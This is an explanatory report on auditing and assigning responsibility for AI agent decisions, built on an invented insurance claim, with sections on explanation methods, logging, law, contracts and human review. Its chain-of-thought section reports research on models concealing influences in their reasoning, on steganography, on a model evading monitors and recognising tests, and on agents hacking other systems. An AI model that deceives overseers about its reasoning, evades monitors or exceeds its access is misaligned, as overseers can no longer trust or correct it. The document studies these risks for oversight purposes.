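| What the agent receives | Refusals in 100 runs |
|---|---|
| Everything in the record | 90 |
| Everything except the note about damp | 30 |
| Everything except photographs 2 and 4 | 40 |
| Everything except the note and those photographs | 20 |

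In its letter, the agent mentioned only the staining in photographs 2 and 4. These results suggest that the staining mattered, but that the agent would probably have paid the claim if the file had not contained a note about a different room. The customer's lawyer could use this finding to challenge the refusal.

One rerun for each row would not have been enough. Without the note, the agent still refused 30 times in 100, so a single rerun would have had a 30 per cent chance of suggesting that the note made no difference. Removing a document might also prompt the agent to search for something else, so replacing the note with a harmless one of similar length would be a cleaner test. The table needs its last row because, if the note and the photographs had each been enough to trigger a refusal, removing either one alone would have changed little. Even a careful test can show only how the agent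 tends to behave with this file, not what happened inside the model in the original run.

### Feature attribution and counterfactual explanation

Two common methods of explanation build on this kind of comparison.

Feature attribution divides the credit for a result among the inputs. One widely used version, the Shapley value, comes from game theory. It adds the inputs in every possible order, measures how much each one changes the result when it is added, and averages those changes. In the example, the note raises refusals from 20 to 40 if it is added before the photographs, and from 30 to 90 if it is added after them. The average of those increases, 20 and 60 points, gives the note a Shapley value of 40. The photographs add 10 points if they are added first and 50 if they are added second, so their value is 30. The two values sum to 70 points, the full rise from 20 to 90.

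An auditor who calculated these values for many claims could discover that old notes affect decisions more than anyone intended. For a single claim, the values can be misleading. A reader could take 40 and 30 for separate contributions, when neither input has much effect without the other. The values also depend on how an input is removed. Replacing the photographs with blank images could give a different result from replacing them with pictures of a clean floor. The note has a higher value than the photographs even though it concerns the wrong room, so a high value doesn't show that an input supports the decision.

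Calculating the values exactly soon becomes impractical. The decision record lists nine inputs, counting each photograph separately, which gives 512 combinations. At 100 runs each and 24 seconds a run, testing them one after another would take two weeks, so software usually tests only a sample of the combinations.

A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have led to a different result. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed the idea in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (2017), partly as a way to give people a useful explanation under European data protection law without disclosing how a model works. In their example, a lender refuses a loan to someone who earns £30,000 a year, and tells the applicant that an income of £45,000 would have been enough. The method looks for an altered input, x′, that makes this expression as small as possible:

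`λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)`

Here x is the original input, x′ is the altered input, f(x′) is the model's output for x′, y′ is the result the person wanted, and d measures how far x′ is from x. The first term penalises altered inputs that fail to give the desired result, and the second penalises large changes. Raising λ puts more weight on getting the desired result.

For the kitchen floor, a counterfactual explanation might be "without the note about damp, we would probably have paid". The customer can act on this by pointing out that the note concerns another room. But "without photographs 2 and 4, we would probably have paid" is also true, and an insurer that wanted to discourage an appeal would choose that one. Wachter and colleagues recommend giving several different counterfactuals, which makes it harder for the insurer to do this. A counterfactual can also be useless to the customer.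 The smallest change to a photograph that reverses the decision may be a slight alteration of a few thousand pixels that no person would notice. That would worry the insurer's engineers, but it would not help the customer decide whether to appeal.

### How far to trust the model's own reasoning

The most convenient explanation is the one the model writes itself. Reasoning models produce a chain of thought, a text in which they work through a problem before answering. The claims agent might write that the stain in photograph 2 has a brown edge, that such edges take weeks to form, and that the exclusion therefore applies. This text can be very useful to an investigator because it can reveal a misreading that a table of refusal rates would not, such as one that links the old note to the kitchen.

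Like any reason an agent states, though, this text may not match the process that produced the answer. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) describes three ways this can happen. A model may settle on an answer early and then write a justification for it. It may need to write text to carry out a calculation that the words don't describe. Or it may hide information in its choice of words (steganography). Each needs its own test. Researchers can plant a clue and see whether the model mentions using it, damage the reasoning and see whether the answer gets worse, or reword the reasoning and see whether hidden information is lost.

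A 2025 study by Chen and colleagues at Anthropic used the first of these tests. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), they added six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions from two standard benchmarks, then checked whether the model mentioned a hint that had influenced its answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. Unfaithful reasoning tended to be longer than faithful reasoning, so a detailed account is not necessarily honest. Models that learned in training to exploit hints for reward mentioned this in their reasoning less than 2 per cent of the time.

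Both models are now old. Young repeated the experiment with 12 open-weight models and 498 questions. Each model answered a question without a hint, then again with a hint that pointed to a wrong answer, such as "a Stanford professor believes the answer is B". Young counted the hint as an influence only if the model switched to the hinted answer, which happened 10,276 times. A language model then judged whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint.

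Models acknowledged the hint in 69.7 per cent of these cases overall, ranging from 39.7 per cent for the worst model to 89.9 per cent for the best. They were most open about hints that involved breaking rules, such as a stolen answer key (79.4 per cent), and least open about hints claiming that they had chosen the same answer before (35.5 per cent). That last kind of hint is uncomfortably close to the insurance example, where an old file note might lead an agent to repeat an earlier conclusion.

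These percentages depend heavily on the method. A different way of judging the same cases raised the overall rate from 69.7 to 82.6 per cent. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 per cent, almost twice its score in the Anthropic study. Young suggests that his more explicit hints, the different judge or an update to the model may explain the gap. He ran each question without a hint only once, so a few answers may have changed by chance. None of the questions resembled an insurance claim.

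Using a simple keyword count, Young found references to the hint in about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning texts but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers. For OpenAI's open model, GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 and 0 per cent. A company that stores only the final answer may therefore discard the only mention of what actually influenced it.

Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found it on ordinary test questions, where reasoning models were more faithful than other models, but not entirely so. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) describes reasoning by Claude that looked responsible even though the model had replaced its assigned task with a safety assessment. A reader could notice this only by comparing the reasoning with the original instruction, so the insurer needs to keep the two together.

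The newest evidence suggests the problem may be getting worse. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, published on 3 September, reports a decline in monitorability, which is how well a reader or another program can detect what a model is doing from what it writes and does. Astra was less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to include incriminating information in its chain of thought, and better at controlling what it wrote there. In one test, models had to follow a rule while reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. When the reasoning was around 1,000 fragments long, Astra succeeded 60.9 per cent of the time, compared with 16.1 per cent for Sol.

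OpenAI adds that its evidence of Astra evading monitors comes largely from tests in which researchers told it to do so, and that it found no sign of steganography. The tests without such instructions are more relevant to the insurer. In those tests, OpenAI traced most of the decline to shorter or even empty reasoning, and the gap largely closed when Astra's reasoning was longer. The gap did not close in two sets of tasks, where a change that the researchers made to the task shifted Astra's answers but the chain of thought gave what looked like an independent rationale. In one of those sets, on health questions, Astra's final answers did mention the influence more often than Sol's. It is therefore safer for an auditor to compare the reasoning with the answer than to assume that the reasoning discloses more.

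Outsiders can check little of this. Davies and Bearman found that no leading developer reports a full set of faithfulness tests. Developers also have reasons to withhold raw reasoning, since competitors could train their own models on it and it sometimes contains dangerous information. The insurer may therefore get only a summary, or nothing. Where written reasoning is available, it is worth keeping because it gives an auditor leads to test by changing the inputs.

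### Whether testing matters more than explanation

Since explanations of single outputs are unreliable, a company might reasonably focus on documenting its process and testing outcomes instead. London made a similar argument about medicine in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades without knowing how it worked, because they had good evidence that it worked. By the same logic, a regulator should ask how often the claims agent wrongly refuses burst-pipe claims, and who approved it knowing that figure, before asking for an explanation of how it assessed a stain. An error rate is also harder to fake than a fluent explanation, if someone independent chooses the test claims.

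This seems right for deciding whether to use the agent at all, but tests have their own weaknesses. An agent may reach correct results for bad reasons and then fail when the mix of claims changes. For example, it may rely on old notes about damp because they happened to go with slow leaks in the test claims. Some models can also detect when they are being tested. Apollo Research examined Astra before its release and found that the model's reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 50.6 per cent of samples at the highest effort setting. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence either way. This is probably less of a concern for the insurer, because an old claim looks much like a live one.

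The argument is much less convincing to the customer. An agent that is right 99 per cent of the time still makes 20 mistakes a day at this insurer, so its average accuracy doesn't show that it decided the kitchen floor claim correctly. But the customer doesn't need an explanation of how the model works internally. A handler can look at the photographs and the plumber's report and say which evidence, if any, supports the exclusion. The insurer would then be giving its own justification and taking responsibility for it. If the handler finds no such evidence, the insurer should pay, whatever caused the refusal.

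Knowing the cause of a decision matters more when it may be something that should have played no part. Suppose the agent refuses more claims from one poorer district, and each letter cites a plausible stain. Reading the letters would not show whether the district affected the decisions. An auditor could instead take 1,000 past claims from elsewhere and run each one twice, first unchanged and then with only the postcode changed to one in that district. At 24 seconds a run, this would take about 13 hours. If refusals rose from 100 to 160, the postcode would be influencing decisions even though no letter mentioned it. If they stayed at 100, the agent might still be recognising the district from another detail, such as the name of a local plumber, and the auditor would have to change that too.

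## Who answers for a decision made across several companies' systems?

An auditor can rerun a claim with a different postcode only if the insurer holds everything that went into the decision, and other companies usually hold part of it. The old note about damp, for example, was a scan of a handwritten page from 2023 with the heading "Bathroom". The claims agent sent the scan to another company's document-reading service and put the text it returned in the prompt to the language model. If the service dropped the heading, the agent had no information showing that the note concerned a different room. If the service returned the heading, the agent or the model failed to use it. The insurer needs to find out which happened before it can fix the fault or ask a supplier to share the cost.

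The delegation chain looks like this:

```
customer
   |    claim form and photographs
insurer (head of claims)
   |    instruction set 31, refusals up to €5,000
claims agent
   |--- document-reading service   (scan out, text back)
   |--- model provider             (prompt out, answer back)
```

The customer starts the process, but authority begins with the head of claims, and each handoff below her passes some of it on. The damage-assessment agent and its weather report form a third branch, which has the same problems.

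| Party | What it holds | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | Original photographs, plumber's report, refusal letter | Any record of how the insurer decided |
| Insurer | Policy, scan of the note, instruction set 31 | The text that the service returned, the exact model release |
| Claims agent, run by the insurer | Nine of its 12 actions | The content of its calls to other companies |
| Document-reading service | Scan, returned text and software version, for 30 days | The claim number, and what the text was for |
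| Model provider | Exact release, server records, perhaps the prompt and answer for a while | The policy, and whether a letter went out |

In this example, the chain of records breaks at the document-reading service. The insurer's log contains the call to the service but not the text it returned. The service filed the request under its own number and deleted the text on 12 March, so an investigator who asks for it on 20 March can't get it. Sending the scan through the service again wouldn't prove what the original text said, because the company may have changed its software since February.

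When a decision crosses company boundaries, the organisation that has to explain it often doesn't hold the evidence, according to Piernot in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, an analysis for an association of privacy professionals. Companies often log what goes into an AI service and what comes out, but omit the model version, the retrieved documents and the settings that shaped the result. Better logging inside each company may not solve the problem. In a hypothetical case from an opinion article in Observer, a patient receives the wrong medicine at the end of a chain that runs across five companies. Each company can produce a log that clears it, but none has recorded what passed between them.

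### Connecting the records

The easiest fix is for every company to log a shared identifier. When the claim arrives, the insurer generates a long random number for it. The agent sends that number with every call, together with a second number for the step that made the call, and each company writes both into its log. If the document-reading service calls another company, it passes on the first number and replaces the second with one for its own step. An investigator can then collect the logs, find the entries with the first number, and use the second to work out who called whom. The W3C's Trace Context standard defines a format for these numbers, which OpenTelemetry uses.

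Matching numbers show only that the companies labelled their records as belonging together. Software can drop a label or copy it onto the wrong request, and the label doesn't record what was sent. So both sides also need to log a hash of what they sent and what they received. If the service's hash of the returned text matches the agent's, the text didn't change on the way. If the hashes differ, either the text changed or one of the logs is wrong, and the companies can't tell which from the hashes alone. The service could prevent a dispute over this by signing the text before returning it. If the insurer keeps the signed text, it can prove what it received even after the service has deleted its copy.

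### Identifying an agent and what it may do

The document-reading service also needs to identify whose software is calling it. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan et al., 2024) proposes giving each instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session, an identifier linked to information that others may need. Investigators could use it to find out whom to investigate after an incident, and anyone dealing with a malfunctioning system could use it to find out whom to contact to shut it down. For the claims agent, the linked information might include the insurer's name, the version number (4.2), the model provider and a phone number staffed at night.

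An identifier alone is easy to copy. If the agent also signs its messages with a secret key, the service can confirm that each message came from a holder of that key. The service still can't confirm that the software using the key is version 4.2, or that nobody has stolen the key. The linked information is only as reliable as whoever entered it. Identity also doesn't imply permission, since the insurer's agent may be what it claims to be and still not be authorized to send out a customer's old file.

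South and colleagues dealt with permission in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025). They extended OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, the standards behind buttons that let people sign in to one website with an account from another. Their design uses three signed digital documents, or tokens: one identifies the person, one identifies the agent, and a delegation token connects them. At the insurer it could work as follows:

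1. The head of claims signs in, and the insurer's identity system issues a token stating who she is.
2. The claims agent has its own token, with its version and operator.
3. She issues a delegation token. It permits this agent to refuse water-damage claims up to €5,000 and to send scans to one named service, until 31 March.
4. The agent presents the token when it calls the service. The service checks the signature, the expiry date, the permitted actions and whether she has revoked the token.
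5. The service logs the token's number with the request, which ties its own record to her authorisation.

If the service then used another company, it would need a narrower token, such as one covering a single scan for the next minute. Without that token, there would be evidence of authority only for the first supplier.

A valid delegation token proves that a holder of her key granted these permissions to this agent, and that nobody has altered them since. It doesn't prove that the insurer had entitled her to grant them, or that the agent used them well. The refusal of the €4,200 claim was within the limit, so it would have passed every check. Software also can't check a limit that can't be expressed in structured form, such as "within policy terms". South and colleagues suggest translating plain-language instructions into structured permissions that people can audit, which helps with the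 parts that have a structured equivalent.

Revocation works only if the receiving company checks for it, and banks have started to write contracts for cases where they don't. Under Wells Fargo's terms from 24 November 2026, the bank treats an AI agent's instructions as given and approved by the customer, according to Realtid's *Bankerna*, a Swedish news report. The customer must withdraw the agent's permission in time and keep proof, and remains liable until the bank has been told. A spokesperson said customers can give and withdraw permission outside the bank's systems, where the bank can't always see it. One consultant asked what would happen if a customer could prove that the agent had received an order to stop but carried on. If the bank checked a delegation token before every transaction, it would reject the agent's first request after the customer revoked permission, and both sides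 would have a record of the time.

American legislators have begun to propose rules for AI agents. A House bill from September, the Stop Rogue AI Act, would have the government's standards institute write standards for finding, verifying and monitoring agents. One of its sponsors compared the idea to a licence plate, according to IANS's *US lawmakers seek controls on rogue AI*. A separate discussion draft by Senator Mark Warner covers agents that act for consumers on large online platforms. It would require a user's authorisation to be "transparent, documented, scope-limited, and revocable" (Goodman, 2026, *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*), which closely describes a delegation token.

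### Did anyone ask the agent to do it?

Even with a complete set of tokens, an investigator may not know what prompted an action. In their study of the personal assistant OpenClaw, Gruber and Hilgert suggest tracing each action back through the session transcript to a user's message, a scheduled task, a stored memory or the agent's own earlier reasoning. They sort actions by origin into four categories. The examples below are for the invented insurer, and the last column is an inference from them that the study doesn't make.

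| Origin | Example | Whom to question first |
|---|---|---|
| Directly instructed | Sending a letter after a refusal | Whoever gave the instruction |
| Interpreted from an ambiguous instruction | Treating doubtful stains as slow leaks in response to the 8 per cent target | The manager who set the target |
| Started by the agent | Searching old claims when no instruction mentioned them | Whoever gave the agent access to them |
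| Indeterminate | Buying a weather report, with no record of which agent wanted it | Whoever was responsible for the log |

Gruber and Hilgert describe this work as interpretation, and their findings show how easily an investigator could misread the record. When OpenClaw's main agent hands a task to a subagent, the subagent's transcript can record the request as a message from the "user". Someone who read only that transcript would mistake the main agent's own request for a human instruction. An investigator can correct this mistake in OpenClaw because both transcripts are usually on the same disk and linked by session numbers. If the insurer's agent hands work to another company's agent, the two transcripts are on different companies' servers.

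The second category depends heavily on the model's written reasoning, which the provider may withhold. OpenClaw received only a summary of the reasoning from the current Claude and Gemini models, along with an encrypted block that the investigator can't read. OpenClaw's runtime logs can expose tampering, since a tool call that appears in the log but not in the transcript suggests that someone edited the transcript. But the software deletes log files older than 24 hours, usually when it next starts. If an incident came to light after a week, an investigator would probably have only the transcript.

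### What courts have done

In law, an "agent" is a person or company authorized to act on another's behalf. A computer program doesn't qualify and is instead an instrument of whoever uses it, according to the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American law cited in Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026). A company that tells a customer "the AI did it" is therefore in a weak legal position, whatever philosophers conclude about the responsibility gap.

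In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that its chatbot was a separate entity, responsible for its own statements. Barnes Law's *AI Liability In Business Contracts* (2026) sets out the facts. After his grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot about bereavement fares. It replied that a passenger could buy a ticket at the normal price and apply for the reduced fare within 90 days. Air Canada's policy didn't allow this, and the airline refused him a refund. The Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website and found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation, even though the correct information appeared elsewhere on the site.

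The tribunal handles small disputes, and its decisions don't bind other courts. The evidence was also unusually simple, because Moffatt had kept a screenshot of the chatbot's answer that could be compared with the policy. The customer with the ruined floor has a letter, but that dispute is about how software read a photograph and a note. And the tribunal only had to decide between the airline and its passenger, without dividing the blame among suppliers.

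*Mobley v. Workday* comes closer to that problem. Derek Mobley says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that screen applicants with Workday's software and was rejected every time. He and other applicants sued Workday, not the employers, alleging discrimination by age, race, disability and, in a claim added this year, sex. Montgomery (2026), in *Assigning Responsibility When AI Discriminates Against Job Applicants*, sees Workday's defence as the inverse of Air Canada's, because the airline blamed the software while Workday says that people at the employer decide. She considers both the same evasion. Her view seems too quick, because employers do choose which features to switch on, and whether their choices or Workday's software caused a rejection is a factual question.

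Strydom (2026) explains in *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer's Own Settings* that in July 2024 the court allowed the applicants to argue that Workday acted as the employers' legal agent. The court contrasted Workday with the maker of a spreadsheet that an employer uses to filter out everyone over 40. The spreadsheet's maker takes no part in the hiring, but according to the applicants, Workday's tools rejected some candidates and recommended others. The age claim therefore covers only people whose applications went through Workday's own AI, not people screened solely on criteria the employer chose.

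Applying that line requires records, and no party seems to have all of them. In May 2026 the applicants asked for the employers' applicant data. The court refused because they hadn't shown that Workday controlled it. In July the court found that the data is stored in password-protected customer accounts, which Workday's contracts forbid it to access freely. The court also held that Workday's bias tests of one tool, Candidate Skills Match, are privileged because its lawyers had curated the data and used the results for legal advice. An employer that wanted to use such tests in its defense would have to run its own.

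The case is still undecided. In June the court rejected most of Workday's latest attempt to have claims dismissed, but Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire* stresses that the court did not rule on whether the tools discriminate. More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the court to stop them from suing as a group, and opposed a wider class action on behalf of what it said could be millions of applicants. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the filings, in which Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenged". Workday also argues that for the overwhelming majority of the 15,000 there is no evidence that its AI scored them, and that the data in the case doesn't include applicants' ages. The court will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

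Workday may be right that its AI never processed most of these people's applications. It says that only 112 of the roughly 600 employers named in the applicants' declarations had switched on one of the disputed features. But a rejected applicant cannot tell which employers those were. If each rejection had included an identifier linked to a record of the features in use, the parties could have settled this point without years of argument.

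### What supplier contracts promise

Courts decide what a company owes to outsiders, but how much it can recover from suppliers depends on its contracts, which tend to favour the supplier. Meta's Commercial Terms, effective 30 October 2026, make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI features and the content they produce. Separate terms for its business agents require customers to cover Meta's losses and legal fees from claims about the agents' use, and exclude Meta's liability for lost profits as far as the law allows. National Law Review's *Meta's New Commercial Terms* gives the example of an agent on WhatsApp that misstates a shop's refund policy. The shop might face its customer's claim and have to pay for Meta's defence, although it knows the least about how the model works.

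Negotiated contracts often aren't much better. Mondaq's *Spotlight On Agentic AI*, which discusses UK contracts, says suppliers of AI agents typically promise reasonable care and skill, or good industry practice. Both promises concern how the supplier develops the agent, and suppliers usually refuse to guarantee that its output will be accurate. To recover the cost of the kitchen floor, the insurer would probably have to show that the document-reading company was careless in building or testing its service, and the evidence for that is in that company's files.

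Some contracts include an indemnity, a promise to reimburse the deployer for certain claims. As the Observer article points out, an indemnity doesn't stop anyone from suing the deployer, almost certainly has a cap, and doesn't bind the deployer's customers or its regulator. The policyholder never agreed to these terms, so the insurer still has to answer the complaint.

### The AI Agent Accountability Act

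A bill in the United States Senate would make both developers and users of AI agents liable, but only for hacking. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026, after OpenAI's agents had repeatedly broken into other organisations' systems. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, an operator would be liable for knowingly running an agent that recklessly causes damage or loss by hacking. A developer would be criminally and civilly liable for failing to build reasonable safeguards when it knew, or had reason to know, that its agent could hack. Federal and state attorneys general could sue to stop violations by either.

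The bill responds to a difficulty with existing law. As Dickinson Wright explains, hacking offences generally require intent or knowledge, and a company may not know that its agent has broken into anything. The bill wouldn't cover the refused claim, which involved no hacking, but it might matter to an insurer whose agent guessed a password to look at a plumber's invoices. The dispute would then depend on what the insurer and the developer knew about the agent's behaviour, so test results and earlier warnings would be important evidence.

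The bill isn't law. On 9 November, Dickinson Wright was still describing what would happen "if it passes". Bills that Congress hasn't passed lapse when its term ends in early January, and both houses will then have Democratic majorities, as Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Unless Congress passes the bill before then, the senators will have to reintroduce it.

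### The contract terms a deployer needs

The EU AI Act already gives providers and deployers some separate duties, but until the law requires more of suppliers, a deployer has to get its evidence from them by contract. Four contract terms matter most.

The contract should give the insurer access to the log of each call and list the fields each log must contain. For the document-reading service, these would include the shared identifier, the software version, the settings, and hashes of the scan and the returned text. A right to "reasonable information" would leave the insurer arguing about what is reasonable while the customer waits. Given the ruling on Workday's bias tests, the insurer should also ask for test results in a form it may show to a regulator or a court, and specify who can release data held in its account on the supplier's servers.

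Notice of model changes lets the insurer test a new version on old claims before it affects new ones. Thirty days would probably be enough for a routine update if the old version keeps running during that time. Urgent security fixes can't wait, so the supplier should report them within a day or so. Notice should also cover new features and default settings. Workday bought the company behind some of the disputed tools after the lawsuit began, and Strydom warns that the product an employer configured may not be the one now running.

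Retention periods need to match the time in which someone can complain. If customers have a year to challenge a refusal, a supplier that deletes its records after 30 days will have no record of the decision for most of that year. Keeping every scan for a year would create the same privacy problem as any permanent record, but the supplier could keep hashes and version numbers for longer than the content. The contract should also let the insurer order the supplier to stop deleting a claim's records as soon as a complaint arrives.

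Help in investigations means a named contact, a deadline for answering, and access to someone who can explain the records. The duty should continue after the contract ends and bind the supplier's subcontractors, because one of them may hold the missing record. The parties should agree in advance who pays, or the supplier can make a €4,200 dispute too expensive to investigate.

Large buyers may be able to insist on all this, and the Observer article predicts that they will do so before regulators act. A small firm that accepts Meta's terms by continuing to use its products can't negotiate any of it. It can still record its own side of every handoff, including what it sent, what came back, when each happened, and which version the supplier named. If the invented insurer had saved the text that the document-reading service returned, it could have searched that text for the word "Bathroom" without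 the service's help.

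## Does a person who checks the AI's work keep it accountable?

Good records help the insurer investigate a wrong refusal after the customer has received it, but a reviewer could stop it before it goes out. Suppose two reviewers split the job of approving the 2,000 decisions the insurer's claims agent makes each day. If each works seven hours, they have about 25 seconds per claim. If 3 per cent of the agent's decisions are wrong and the reviewers catch 40 per cent of those, they stop 24 errors a day and approve the other 36.

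The 40 per cent figure is invented, and a real insurer would have to measure its own. Reviewers also make mistakes. If these two wrongly overturned 1 per cent of the agent's 1,940 correct decisions, they would add about 19 errors, and their day's work would leave the insurer with only about five fewer errors overall.

Small gains like this would not be surprising. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than a hundred studies of people and AI making decisions together. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. The shortfall was clearest in decision tasks and where the AI was better than the people. Someone who approves the work of an accurate agent is in roughly that position.

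### Why reviewers approve wrong decisions

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying problem in industrial processes and aircraft, where machines had taken over routine control and people watched for faults. Automation left operators with the hardest cases but took away the daily practice that would have prepared them. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that people who oversee AI agents face the same problem.

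Automation bias begins with the first thing the reviewer sees on her screen. If that is the AI's recommendation, "refuse, gradual damage, staining in photographs 2 and 4", she will look for staining in photograph 2 and find it. She might have noticed the clean skirting board if nobody had told her what to look for. People agree with a suggestion more readily when they see it before forming their own view, an effect called anchoring. Fluent text and citations make the bias worse, because people tend to take them as signs of accuracy.

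Approval fatigue sets in when someone has to approve so many things that she stops paying attention to them. At an error rate of 3 per cent, the reviewer meets a wrong decision about once in 33 claims, or once every 14 minutes. For all the other claims, clicking "approve" without reading gives the same result as careful work.

She may also lose situation awareness, her grasp of what the system is doing and why. She sees the final letter but not the 12 actions behind it, so she doesn't know that a filter blocked the first version. She may not know about the new target of 26 January either. Experienced programmers have a similar difficulty with coding agents, according to research that Mitchell and colleagues cite. Some assume that the agent will do what its plan says, and that code is correct if it passes its tests.

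People who try to check everything don't necessarily do better. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, asked psychologists and computer scientists to check an AI system's grading of student tests. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many went through every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They were happier looking for the AI's typical mistakes or concentrating on borderline cases. This was a short workshop exercise, but the insurer's reviewers would work all day with only ten seconds more per claim.

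### Do people lose the skill they need?

The evidence on loss of skill comes mainly from medicine. During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer, and some clinics use AI that marks suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021. The centres then used it on some days but not others, so the researchers could compare examinations done without AI from before and after the system was introduced.

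In the three months before AI was introduced, doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 unassisted examinations (28.4 per cent). In the three months after, they did so in 145 of 648 unassisted examinations (22.4 per cent). This is a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The number of advanced adenomas per examination did not change.

This was an observational study, so something other than AI may have caused the fall. The fall persisted when the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. But Poland suspended its bowel-screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. They carried out 1,382 examinations in the second period, with and without AI, up from 795 in the first. The new patients may have differed in ways nobody recorded, and busier doctors may have hurried,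 though the study has no data on how long they spent looking.

In the study's second period, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3 per cent of examinations they did with AI, which is also below the earlier rate without it. The difference could be due to chance. If it isn't, either doctors had become worse at finding adenomas, even with the AI's help, or the later patients had fewer to find.

A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill among doctors who used AI and then stopped. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 per cent of examinations before the AI period and 27.2 per cent after it. The rate for less experienced doctors rose from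 31.9 per cent to 39.5 per cent with AI, then fell to 36.3 per cent without it. Once the researchers allowed for differences between patients, the rates before and after the AI period were about the same. Some of the less experienced doctors did few examinations in the last phase, so the trial could have missed a modest change.

The two studies are compatible, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days and the Norwegian ones had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any deskilling may fade once doctors stop using AI. If so, it may be a lapse of attention rather than a loss of skill. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who get used to AI become less focused and less motivated without it. A narrative review of AI in clinical reasoning, *Augmentation or erosion?*, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study. An editorial, *Long-term learning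 and not deskilling*, cites a longer study by Okumura and colleagues as reassuring. Detection without AI did not decline in that study, but the doctors may simply have gained experience over its three years.

These results all concern doctors working without AI, so they don't show whether a doctor notices when the AI is wrong. The insurer needs its reviewers to notice such errors. The reviewers may also be worse placed than the doctors in one respect, because a doctor using AI still performs the whole examination, while a reviewer who only approves decisions never handles a claim from start to finish.

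### Whether oversight degrades the overseer

Mitchell and colleagues go further than the medical evidence. They claim that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that people who supervise an AI agent gradually lose the attention, judgement and knowledge they need to supervise it.

Mitchell and colleagues start from the need for oversight while an agent is running, since nobody can test every possible sequence of actions beforehand. The agent produces more material than a reviewer can read, so she relies on shortcuts. Because the shortcuts usually work, she has fewer occasions to look for evidence or doubt an answer, and her ability to do so weakens. A newcomer may never develop it. The developer may then use approvals to train the next version of the agent. If tired reviewers approve confident summaries that are easy to skim, training can reward the agent for writing more of them, making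 errors harder for the next reviewer to spot. Mitchell and colleagues present this effect of training as a possibility and do not claim to have observed it.

One of the three objections they consider is that people will adapt to agents, just as they learned how far to trust search engines. They reply that a search engine returns a document for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise, often partway through a plan of many steps. They add that agents are changing faster than researchers can study their effects. These replies show that learning how far to trust an agent is harder, but not that people can't do it, and the Norwegian results are a reason to doubt that the damage is permanent.

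Another objection is that better explanations and fuller logs will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, but an explanation can be wrong, it can anchor the reader like any other suggestion, and it helps only someone with the attention to read it. This reply is more convincing, because the full decision record for the kitchen floor has 16 fields and a reviewer with 25 seconds won't read them.

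The remaining objection is that oversight will become unnecessary as developers get better at alignment, which means making AI systems do what people want. Mitchell and colleagues answer that nobody has demonstrated this, and that one of the main alignment methods trains models on people's preferences. Users tend to prefer fluent, agreeable answers, including ones that make them less sceptical, so this method can reward qualities that weaken oversight.

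The paper relies on other people's research and includes no tests of its own. Some of that research is limited, such as programmers' accounts of their own boredom and an early study of brain activity in people writing essays. The claim that reviewers miss errors has better support than the claim that reviewing makes them worse at finding errors. The insurer would have a problem even if only the first claim were true.

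### Who benefits from the signature

A weak check can do harm when people believe it works. Wilson and colleagues report that Green objected in 2022 to rules requiring people to oversee government algorithms, because the rules rest on an unexamined assumption that people can do this effectively. Where they can't, the promise of oversight makes a flawed algorithm look legitimate. An agency can then adopt a system it might otherwise have rejected and "shirk accountability for any harms that result". Wilson and colleagues use "humanwashing" for the wider habit of mentioning a human in the loop to make a system look as good as possible.

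The insurer's board might hesitate to approve an agent that gets 3 per cent of claims wrong, but agree when told that a person checks every decision. The reviewers catch 40 per cent of errors, so 1.8 per cent of decisions would still go out wrong, and the board may never have asked for that figure. The law requires human oversight of some systems, which gives a company another reason to keep reviewers whether or not they catch errors.

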